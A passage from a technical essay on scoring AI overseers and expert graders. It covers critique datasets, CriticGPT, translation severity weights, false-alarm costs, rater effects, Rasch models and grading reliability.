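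Error-grading accuracy is the share of flawed items for which the matcher outputs "equivalent". The matcher's instructions don't specify how to treat extra criticisms, so the score is closer to recall than to precision. For Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus, the reference gives only the location of the first error, so an overseer might get credit for choosing the right step for the wrong reason.

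Recchia and colleagues also measured how well other experts did on most of the datasets. For surgery, the expert baseline is the majority vote of three clinicians, and for the others it comes from individual experts. Meta Python650 is the part of Python650 in which the overseer judges an argument about a program.

| Expert baseline | Match accuracy | Flawed items recognised as flawed | Error identified |
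|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Python650 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.596 |
| CELS Law | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.587 |
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.577 | 0.444 | 0.344 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| CELS Surgery | 0.911 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

Match accuracy includes the correct items, while error grading uses only the flawed ones, so the middle column makes for a fairer comparison. On Meta Python650, programmers recognised 92% of the bad arguments but gave the reference explanation for only 60%. The clinicians' main difficulty on Adversarial MedQA came earlier, since they recognised fewer than half of the flawed answers. (The last two MedQA figures cover 160 and 125 answers, so they are only roughly comparable.)

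An explanation that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. For most of Meta Python650, one programmer's comments serve as the reference and another's as the baseline. If an argument has two flaws and each programmer describes a different one, the second is marked wrong even though both are right. The reference list is incomplete in such cases, which may account for much of the gap.

The problem is worse in Alt Meta Python650, which contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The expert baseline there is only 0.264. It was bound to be low because in most cases only one of the two programmers had noticed any flaw, and Recchia and colleagues used that programmer's comments as the reference and the other's as the baseline.

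Model results also show why the two tasks need separate scores. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.69 on the match task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.70, but GPT-4o identified the error in only 41% of flawed solutions, compared with Claude's 65%. Based on pass-or-fail verdicts alone, they would have seemed about equally good as overseers.

In the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best error-grading scores were 0.804 on Adversarial MedQA and 0.768 on Meta Python650. Both are well above the expert baselines, which are therefore not upper limits on performance. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the datasets remain useful for testing weaker overseers.

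### CriticGPT and its forerunner

Work on model-written critiques predates datasets like these. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise answers, including summaries of texts. Recchia and colleagues report that people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working without them. A comparison like this doesn't need a complete list of flaws if both groups read the same summaries, because the total number of flaws cancels out when one group's recall is divided by the other's. The experimenter still has to check that the reported flaws are real.

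*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on specific passages of ChatGPT's programs. For most of the training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in the programs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

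McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT on both planted bugs and natural ones that contractors had already found in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to catch. Training also left one version of CriticGPT prone to overlooking types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so a high catch rate on planted bugs can overstate how well a critic will do on natural ones.

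Human raters did the matching on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant the critique had definitely missed the known bug, 4 meant the rater was unsure and 7 meant the critique had definitely included it. They also answered questions about whether the critique had missed any severe problems, contained trivial complaints or invented a problem. Raters could therefore credit a critique for finding a serious bug and still record that another of its comments was false.

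CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it invented problems more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to contain an invented one. They controlled this trade-off by generating many critiques and selecting one by its predicted quality plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it commented on. They didn't know which balance would be best for training.

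Human-model teams did well on this trade-off. Contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than contractors alone. Contractors seem to have helped most by removing bad comments, since they added new comments less often.

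Raters agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a known bug for reference. They often disagreed on poorly rated code without a carefully described bug. Even an incomplete defect list can therefore make expert judgements of a critique more consistent.

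Finding listed bugs didn't always lead to better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed its tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues generated many solutions to find suitable pairs, but only one critique per solution. They suspect the remaining bugs were too hard for a single critique to catch.

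## Giving severe errors more weight

Plain recall gives an overseer the same credit for every defect. Suppose an AI-written report contains one critical flaw and ten minor ones. Overseer X finds all ten minor flaws but misses the critical one, for a recall of 10/11, or 0.91. Overseer Y finds only the critical flaw, for a recall of 1/11, or 0.09. Anyone about to act on the report would probably still rather have Y check it.

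The obvious remedy is to weight each flaw by severity, then divide the weight of the flaws an overseer finds by the total weight of all the flaws. If the critical flaw counts 25 and each minor one counts 1, X scores 10/35, or 0.29, and Y scores 25/35, or 0.71. With a critical weight of *w*, X scores 10/(10 + *w*) and Y scores *w*/(10 + *w*), so they tie when *w* is 10. Y is the better overseer only if the critical flaw is more than ten times as bad as a minor one, which someone has to judge.

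### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The best-developed system of severity weights comes from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, dates from 2014. An evaluator marks each error in a translation and gives it a type and a severity level. The types fall under seven broad headings, one of which is accuracy, with subtypes such as omission and mistranslation. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the current version, which has four severity levels by default:

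| Severity | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on use or understanding, for example through a change of meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

The penalty for a text is

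penalty = sum over all errors of (severity multiplier × error-type weight)

The type weight is normally 1, but a client with legal texts might raise it for accuracy errors. The evaluator divides the penalty by the length of the text and compares the result with a threshold. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a text passes with up to 10 penalty points per 1,000 words.

The report with one critical flaw and ten minor ones has 35 points, so it would fail if it were 1,000 words long. At 5,000 words, it would have 7 points per 1,000 words and would pass despite the critical flaw. Many quality systems avoid this by failing any text that contains even one critical error.

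Dividing by length can be too lenient on major errors as well. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation. A proportional rule would fail a seven-page sample at seven such errors, but the buyer would rather fail it at three or four.

### Expert error marking against crowd ratings

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used MQM to re-examine the 2020 results of WMT, an annual machine-translation conference. WMT had ranked translations by ratings from 0 to 100, given by crowd workers for Chinese to English and by a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in ten translations of each text, including two or three by humans. Three translators marked each segment.

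The rankings changed a great deal under MQM. The three human translations into German, which had come first, fourth and tenth in WMT's ranking, took the top three places. In Chinese to English, a human translation that had come last of the nine rated moved up to second of ten.

The raters had changed along with the method, and their expertise probably explains most of the change at the top of the rankings. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals rate the segments from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and this group too ranked every human translation above the machine translations. When crowd workers used the same scale, one human translation came fifth in German and another came seventh in English. Error marking did show a larger gap between the human and machine translations, and it recorded which errors caused that gap.

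Freitag and colleagues simplified the weights. They deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a hopelessly garbled segment. They dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about which errors were critical and which were major. After trying weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, they chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. This reason is statistical and doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

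The exact weight hardly affected their rankings. Ranking by major errors alone would have swapped just one neighbouring pair in each language direction. In Chinese to English, minor errors lowered every translation's score by between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment, while major errors lowered it by between 2.71 and 5.08, so the major errors decided the order. Weights matter much more for X and Y, because each is good at finding what the other misses.

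### Translation evaluations in 2025 and 2026

WMT now uses a simpler method for most language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for only two language pairs and Error Span Annotation for the others. In this method, annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The overall scores determine the ranking, so the method needs no severity weights.

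An overall score can rank translations differently from a weighted sum of their errors, even when the same experts supply both. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026), 13 professional translators marked errors in eight English-to-Russian translations of the same texts and also scored them for accuracy and fluency. The human translation ranked first on the average of the two scores, just ahead of a machine translation (83.94 to 83.87). It ranked third on weighted errors, with 9.38 penalty points per segment against 8.21 for that machine translation.

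For 2026, WMT chose a contrastive version, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 49.1% of the 561,481 marked errors in the released data are major. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the format on English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. But annotators marked fewer errors, about 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. That may be harmless in a ranking, but it would be a drawback for anyone using the marks as a reference defect list.

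WMT still uses severity weights in its competition for automatic error detectors, which is close to a test of overseers. Each program marks errors in translations, and the organisers compare its marks with human ones. Under the WMT (2026) rules, a major error counts 1 and a minor one 0.25.

### Four ways to combine severities

The simplest rule is the weighted sum already used for X and Y. If *fᵢ* is 1 when the overseer finds flaw *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the flaw's severity weight, then

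weighted recall = Σ*wᵢfᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

A gate adds a condition, much like the automatic fail in translation:

gated score = weighted recall if the overseer finds every critical flaw, otherwise 0

A cap is milder than a gate. An overseer who misses a critical flaw gets the weighted recall or a fixed maximum such as 0.5, whichever is lower. With many outputs, the experimenter can apply the gate or cap to each output separately and average the results, so that one miss doesn't limit the score for the whole test.

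Lexicographic order works like alphabetical order. Each overseer gets three numbers:

(critical flaws found, major flaws found, minor flaws found)

The overseer with the higher first number wins, and the later numbers only break ties, so no quantity of minor flaws can outweigh a critical one. When an output has one critical flaw and ten minor ones, any critical weight above 10 has the same effect, but with thirty minor flaws even a weight of 25 is too low.

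Expected cost replaces the severity labels with the consequences of missing each flaw:

expected cost = Σ*hᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*)

Here *hᵢ* is the expected harm if flaw *i* passes, which is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. A lower score is better.

These rules can produce four different winners. Suppose a report on building a pendulum clock has two critical flaws, five major ones and ten minor ones. Each critical flaw has a weight of 25, each major one 5 and each minor one 1. One critical flaw is a wall bracket too weak for the clock, with an expected harm of $2,000. The other is the wrong period formula, which makes the design useless, but the builder will notice as soon as the clock runs and will lose only about $200. Each major flaw costs $100 and each minor one $1.

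| | Overseer C | Overseer D | Overseer E | Overseer F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws found | Formula | Both | Both | Bracket |
| Major flaws found | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Minor flaws found | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted recall | **0.71** | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Gated score | 0 | **0.68** | 0.65 | 0 |
| Lexicographic place | 3rd | 2nd | **1st** | 4th |
| Expected cost | $2,000 | $502 | $410 | **$310** |

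C has the highest weighted recall because it found every flaw except the bracket, and those flaws together outweigh the bracket. The gate eliminates C and F, and D then beats E because it found more minor flaws. Lexicographic order ranks E first because of the one major flaw it found. Expected cost ranks F first because the builder would have noticed the wrong formula anyway.

If the weights equal the expected harms, weighted recall and expected cost always rank overseers in the same order on the same outputs. C and F swap ranks here only because the standard weights treat both critical flaws as equally bad. Expected cost is therefore the best choice when someone can estimate the harms. A gate is easier to defend when nobody can estimate them and one missed critical flaw would be unacceptable, but it gives an overseer who finds one of two critical flaws a zero, the same score as one who finds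 nothing.

### Disagreement about severity

Two experts can agree that a flaw exists but disagree about how bad it is, so they agree on both at most as often as they agree that it exists. Lommel and colleagues say that even well-qualified linguists disagree about the extent, type and severity of errors. The raters in Freitag and colleagues' study had the same training and similar workloads, but their average penalties for Chinese-to-English translations ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 points per segment. That range reflects differences in both the errors they found and the severity they assigned, and the study doesn't separate the two.

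Some of the disagreement probably comes from experts imagining different uses for the same text. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, notes in its severity scale that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and harmless elsewhere. Experimenters can reduce this disagreement by telling the experts how the output will be used and by whom, and by defining each severity level by the consequences of the error.

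Using fewer levels also helps, but it loses detail. Popov and colleagues used five levels because they found that many errors fall between minor and major. When an overseer must also state severities, the experimenter can give partial credit for marking the right passage but choosing the wrong severity. WMT's 2025 measure gave half credit in such cases, as *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) explains.

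If several experts grade each flaw, the experimenter has to combine their answers. Suppose one expert rates the flaw that Y found as critical and two rate it as major. Y wins under the mean weight, which is (25 + 5 + 5)/3, or 11.7, but X wins under the median, which is 5. The mean is the better choice if the weights stand for harm and any of the three experts could be right.

### Choosing the weights

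Scoring schemes use different weights. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), multiplies minor, major and critical errors by 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. Popov and colleagues' own score adds up severity levels from 1 to 5, so the worst errors count only five times as much as the mildest. Freitag and colleagues also counted a major error as five minor ones, and WMT's error-detection rules count it as four. Neither of these last two schemes has a critical level, so Y's flaw would count as major.

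| Weight of Y's flaw, if a minor flaw counts 1 | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An experimenter could make either overseer look clearly better by reporting only one of these rows. A more informative report would give the ratio at which the overseers tie, here 10 to 1. The experimenter can then ask experts whether the true ratio is higher or lower, which they may find easier than choosing an exact weight. If the same overseer wins at every plausible ratio, the choice of weights doesn't matter.

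This check matters most when results are close. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data, a system called eTranslation beat Tencent's, with 2.33 penalty points to 2.35. But eTranslation had slightly more points from major errors, so doubling the weight of those errors would make the two systems equal to within rounding. The experimenter should also fix the main weights before seeing any results, to avoid choosing weights that favour a preferred protocol.

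### Rare critical flaws

Large weights make a score depend on a few flaws. If a test contains 100 minor flaws with a weight of 1 and two critical flaws with a weight of 25, missing one critical flaw lowers weighted recall by 25/150, or about 17 percentage points. If the overseer is equally likely to find each flaw and finds them independently, the test measures weighted recall only as precisely as a test with (Σ*wᵢ*)²/Σ*wᵢ*² equally weighted flaws. Here that is 150²/1,350, or about 17 flaws, although the test contains 102.

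A perfect record on critical flaws can also mean little. If an overseer misses each one with probability *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An overseer who catches all 20 critical flaws in a test could still be missing about 14% of them in general (the approximation gives 15%). To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the overseer would have to catch about 300 critical flaws without a miss. If only one output in ten contains a critical flaw, the test would need about 3,000 outputs.

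A rule that requires an overseer to catch every critical flaw in the test is especially sensitive to luck. An overseer that catches 95% of critical flaws has only a 36% chance of catching all 20. Planting more critical flaws gives a better estimate of the miss rate, provided they are about as hard to find as natural ones. But the experimenter then has to reweight the results to match how often such flaws occur in practice, or they will overestimate the expected loss. Reporting recall and the number of flaws for each severity level also helps.

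### The cost of false alarms

All four rules so far ignore false alarms, so an overseer who flags everything gets a perfect score. Expected cost is the easiest to correct:

expected cost = Σ*hᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*) + *c* × (number of false alarms)

where *c* is the cost of dealing with one false alarm, including any damage from "correcting" something that was right. Suppose *c* is $20 for the clock report. An overseer who makes 117 criticisms and finds all 17 flaws also raises 100 false alarms, which cost $2,000. That is as much as overseer C's missed bracket.

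The formula also shows when a doubtful criticism is worth raising. If the criticism has a probability *q* of being right, raising it saves *qh* on average and costs (1 − *q*)*c*, so it is worth raising when *q* is greater than *c*/(*h* + *c*). For the bracket, the threshold is 20/2,020, or about 1%, so an overseer should mention even a faint suspicion. For a minor flaw that costs $1, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

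WMT's 2026 rules deal with false alarms through precision, weighting each claim by the severity the program gave it:

weighted precision = weight of claims that match a flaw / weight of all claims

Suppose Y reports the critical flaw along with five false alarms. With weights of 25 and 1, its weighted precision is 25/30, or 0.83, if it labels the false alarms minor, but only 25/150, or 0.17, if it labels them critical. The larger penalty makes sense if a false critical alarm would hold up a release while a false minor one would waste a few minutes. But this weighting could also reward an overseer for labeling every doubtful flaw minor, so WMT reduces the credit when a program finds a real error but gives it the wrong severity.

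The evaluator chooses the cost of a false alarm, just like the severity weights, so it needs the same sensitivity analysis. Excluding false alarms, overseer F's expected cost was $100 lower than E's. If each false alarm costs $20, F would lose that advantage by raising five more than E, but at $5 each it would have to raise twenty more.

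## Errors made by the expert graders

Most of the scores described so far treat the expert's judgement as correct. But experts also make mistakes, many of which follow regular patterns. Researchers in educational testing, where several people often mark the same exam, call these patterns rater effects. An experimenter who ignores them may blame an overseer for an expert's error.

### Rater effects

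Suppose several experts grade the same five outputs, in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each expert makes a different kind of error.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved grade | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Severity | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Leniency | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Central tendency | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Restricted range | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
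| Drift | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Central tendency means avoiding both ends of the scale. A grader with a restricted range uses only one part of the scale, which can be any part but here is the top. A grader who drifts changes over time, and this one gets harsher.

Suppose an overseer gives every output the grade it deserves. Compared with the severe grader, the overseer is one point off on every output but ranks them in the right order. The grader with central tendency gives outputs 1, 4 and 5 the same grade, so the overseer gets no credit for telling them apart. The drifting grader puts output 5 below output 1, so the overseer appears to have ranked those two in the wrong order.

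Graders who mark several criteria are subject to the halo effect, in which their overall impression of a report influences their marks on individual criteria. Suppose a report deserves 3 for accuracy, 8 for coverage and 7 for clarity, but a grader who enjoyed reading it gives 6 for accuracy. The average rises from 6 to 7, and the marks no longer show that accuracy is the problem.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for these effects in language models. Twelve models each graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human grades and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point difference between the most lenient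 model and the harshest.

Sunkavalli also used English essays graded by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. But trained people don't always match this closely, as the translators in Freitag and colleagues' study showed.

A language model's grading drifts most clearly when a new version replaces the old one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, the grades for the same Portuguese essays fell by 133 points on average. Regrading 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. Marking each criterion in a separate request partly reduced halo. Across six of the cheaper models, the median correlation that Sunkavalli attributes to halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

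Errors in human grades can make models' central tendency look stronger than it is. On the Portuguese essays, the models seemed to give the weakest fifth 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. But some essays were in the strongest fifth only because a human grader had been generous, and a second grader would probably have marked them lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem for the English essays by sorting them by one person's grades and comparing the models' grades with the other person's. The models' grades were still too close to the middle on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth they were too spread out.

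### The many-facet Rasch model

If a harsh expert graded one output and a lenient expert another, their grades aren't directly comparable. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates each grader's severity and corrects for it. In the form used by Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, it is

ln(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where P(*k*) is the probability that a grader gives grade *k*, and

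- θ is the quality of the output;
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good marks are harder to earn on it;
- α is the severity of the grader;
- τₖ is the threshold for grade *k*, which allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others.

All four terms are on a log-odds scale, like the logarithms of strength in the Bradley-Terry model. If a grader's severity rises by 1, the odds that they give the higher of two neighbouring grades rather than the lower fall by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

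For example, take a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, and several criteria with a difficulty of 0. The formula then gives these average grades:

| Quality minus severity | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.40 |

A harsh grader, with a severity of 1, gave output P an average grade of 1.02. According to the table, P's quality minus the grader's severity is −1, so its quality is 0. A lenient grader, with a severity of −1, gave output Q an average of 1.98, so Q's quality is also 0. A grader of average severity would have given both outputs 1.50, although Q's raw average was 0.96 higher than P's.

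Subtracting a fixed number of points from each lenient grade would be simpler but inaccurate near the ends of the scale. One extra unit of severity lowers an output's grade by 0.48 points in the middle of this scale, but by only 0.17 points for an excellent output, when quality minus severity falls from 4 to 3.

The real model has to estimate how severe the graders are and how good the outputs are together, which it can do only if the graders share some outputs. Suppose expert H grades ten reports and gives an average of 4, while expert L grades ten others and gives an average of 6. Either H is harsher or H had worse reports, and we can't tell which from the grades. If both also grade the same five extra reports, and H averages 5 on those while L averages 7, then H is about two points harsher and the original batches were about equally good.

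Five shared reports give only a rough estimate of the difference in severity between two experts. If each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate has a standard error of 0.63 points, which falls to 0.32 with 20 shared reports. Not every pair of experts has to share outputs, as long as a chain of shared outputs connects them all. Assigning outputs at random also helps, because it makes any one expert unlikely to get a much worse batch than the others. But neither method can detect an error that all the experts make. If they are all two points too harsh, there is no difference between them for the model to correct.

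The basic model also assumes that every grader is equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. Extended versions let graders' severity change over time or let graders differ in how they use the scale.

Hierarchical rater models have two stages. The first assumes that each output has an ideal grade, which depends on its quality. The second describes how each grader departs from that ideal. If the ideal grade is 6, one grader might average 5 with little variation, while another averages 6 but often gives 4 or 8. The model can correct for the first grader's severity and give the second grader's grades less weight. It also avoids counting ten grades for one report as ten separate pieces of evidence about the AI that wrote it.

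### Rasch models of language-model graders

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the Rasch model to nine language models' ratings of how hateful social media comments were. The language models answered the same ten questions as the 11,143 people whose ratings had defined the scale. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of them flagged hateful content significantly less readily. For one of these four, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

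On the question about violence, the models agreed fairly well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the estimated thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order. This means the answers didn't work as five increasing steps, another problem that wouldn't show up in agreement statistics. An experimenter who used them as a five-point scale would be counting steps that the graders hadn't really distinguished.

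Hate speech is very different from research reports or programs, so the particular biases may not carry over. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to text summaries, which are closer to the outputs in oversight experiments. It fits the model separately for people and language models, so the two groups can differ in how they use the scale and how harsh they are.

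Correcting for severity also leaves a lot of error. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to estimate each model's average offset and removed it, the typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in the human grades.

### How many graders are enough

Generalizability theory measures how much each source of error contributes. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, older test theory puts all error into a single term, while this approach splits it into parts. In the simplest design, every grader grades every output, and the variance of the grades has three parts:

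total variance = V(outputs) + V(graders) + V(interaction)

V(outputs) is the variance due to real differences in quality, and V(graders) is the variance due to severity. V(interaction) covers cases where a grader is unusually harsh or lenient on a particular output, together with random noise. With *n* graders, the reliability of their average grade is

reliability = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + (V(graders) + V(interaction))/*n*)

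If the same graders grade every output and only the ranking matters, V(graders) drops out, because severity lowers all the outputs equally.

Sunkavalli's Portuguese data allow a finer split, since each model graded each essay three times. Differences between essays, including their topics, account for 60.2% of the variance. Severity accounts for 16.7%, disagreement about particular essays or topics for 15.3%, and variation between runs of the same model for 7.8%. Treating the twelve models as a random sample of possible graders, we can work out the reliability of three designs:

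| Design | Reliability of the grades | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One model, three runs | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Three models, one run each | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Running the same model three times hardly helps, because it is just as harsh each time and tends to misjudge the same essays. Three different models do much better for the same number of grades. But these figures measure only how well the models agree with each other, so any mistake that all of them make counts as a real difference between essays.

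An experimenter with a single grader can't calculate this kind of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against substituting KR-20, a standard measure of consistency among yes-or-no marks. In the paper's example, KR-20 is 0.52, but a judge that made no mistakes would get the same value because the statistic mostly reflects the responses being marked. Repeated runs reveal one kind of error, inconsistency between a grader's own scores. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency in language-model judges across several text-generation tasks.

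When severity isn't a concern, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the effect of adding graders. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *n* similar graders has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, half the variance in a single grader's marks is noise. Averaging three graders' marks cuts the noise variance to a third and leaves the variance from real differences unchanged, so the reliability is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine graders.

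Reliability also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. If real quality and grading noise both have a variance of 4, the reliability is 0.5. If the same grader scores outputs whose quality has a variance of 1, the reliability is only 0.2. Reliability measured on outputs of widely varying quality is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the same experts would be on only the best ones.

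### How noisy grades limit an overseer's score

Random errors in the reference lower the correlation that any overseer can reach. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the overseer × reliability of the reference)

Suppose an overseer knows the exact quality of every output, so its reliability and its true correlation are both 1. If the expert grades have a reliability of 0.6, the overseer's observed correlation with them is √0.6, or about 0.77. A reader who took 1 as the maximum would wrongly conclude that the overseer made frequent mistakes.

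More graders raise the limit. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Graders per output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible correlation | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, a common convention in psychological testing. A reference that only just met this standard would limit a perfect overseer to 0.84.

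Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability corrects for noise in the reference, and can change which overseer looks better. Suppose one overseer has a correlation of 0.65 with a reference whose reliability is 0.5, and another has a correlation of 0.70 with a reference whose reliability is 0.8. The corrected correlations are 0.92 and 0.78, so the first overseer was probably better. If both were scored against the same reference, the correction would not change their order, but noise would still shrink the gap between them and make it harder to detect.

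The correlation between two similar graders estimates the reliability of one. On one of the English essay sets, Sunkavalli found a correlation of 0.62 between the two human graders, while the best language model reached 0.69 with one of them. The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with one grader is √0.62, or about 0.79. This limit is above 0.62 because it is reduced by the errors of only one person instead of two.

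The correction assumes that the overseer's errors are unrelated to the expert's. If both give too much credit to confident writing, their shared mistake raises the correlation, and the correction raises it further, making the overseer look even better. The corrected value also depends heavily on the reliability estimate. An observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.90 if the reliability is 0.6, but 1.11 if it is 0.4, which is impossible for a correlation. It is safer to report the raw value first and the corrected one next to it.

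### MADRAG and one-sided criticism

A protocol can also introduce a rater effect into the overseer's own grades. In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an essay-scoring system around a short debate. An advocate describes an essay's strengths on one criterion, a sceptic describes its weaknesses, and a judge gives the grade. All three are language models. The judge can also read the essay and see similar essays that people have graded, one for each point on the scale where possible.

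Keramati and colleagues tested the effects of changing the debate transcript. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Transcript, one round | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate, then sceptic | 0.26 to 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Sceptic only | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

The ranges cover the four criteria for set 7 and the six for set 8. When the judge had only the sceptic's criticism, agreement fell almost to chance. Keramati and colleagues suggest that purely negative framing leads the judge to score too low or stray from the rubric.

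The drop probably came from a judge that graded harshly and within a narrow range, for example by giving nearly every essay a grade close to the minimum. Under-scoring by a constant amount probably can't explain the whole drop, because it would keep the essays in the right order, and only an enormous deduction would bring agreement this close to zero. These are single runs, so the exact values could change if repeated.

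The full system was also usually too harsh when it made mistakes. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 cases in which the two human graders were within a point of each other but the system was more than a point away from their average. The system graded too low in 146 of them. In 46 of those, the main cause was that the judge treated placeholders such as "@PERSON", which had replaced names in the essays, as writing errors.

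The scored examples helped with central tendency. On set 7, Keramati and colleagues picked out the cases where at least one person had given the highest or lowest possible grade. A single judge working from the rubric came within a point of that grade 48% of the time. Using separate judges for each criterion, with scored examples, raised this to 75%, and adding the debate raised it to 80%. Choosing cases by one person's extreme grade exaggerates the bias, as it did with Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, but it affects all the methods, so the comparison is still useful.

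Keramati and colleagues also report that the GPT-5 version beat human agreement when grading ideas in set 7 (0.75 versus 0.69). But they compared the system with the average of two people's grades, and each person only with the other. Averaging removes some noise, so the system had an easier target. If we treat these values as correlations, a third person who agreed with each of the other two at 0.69 would agree with their average at about 0.75, the same as GPT-5. On set 8, GPT-5 scored 0.67, compared with about 0.61 for a third person by the same calculation, so it may have had a real advantage there.

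### When no single grade is right

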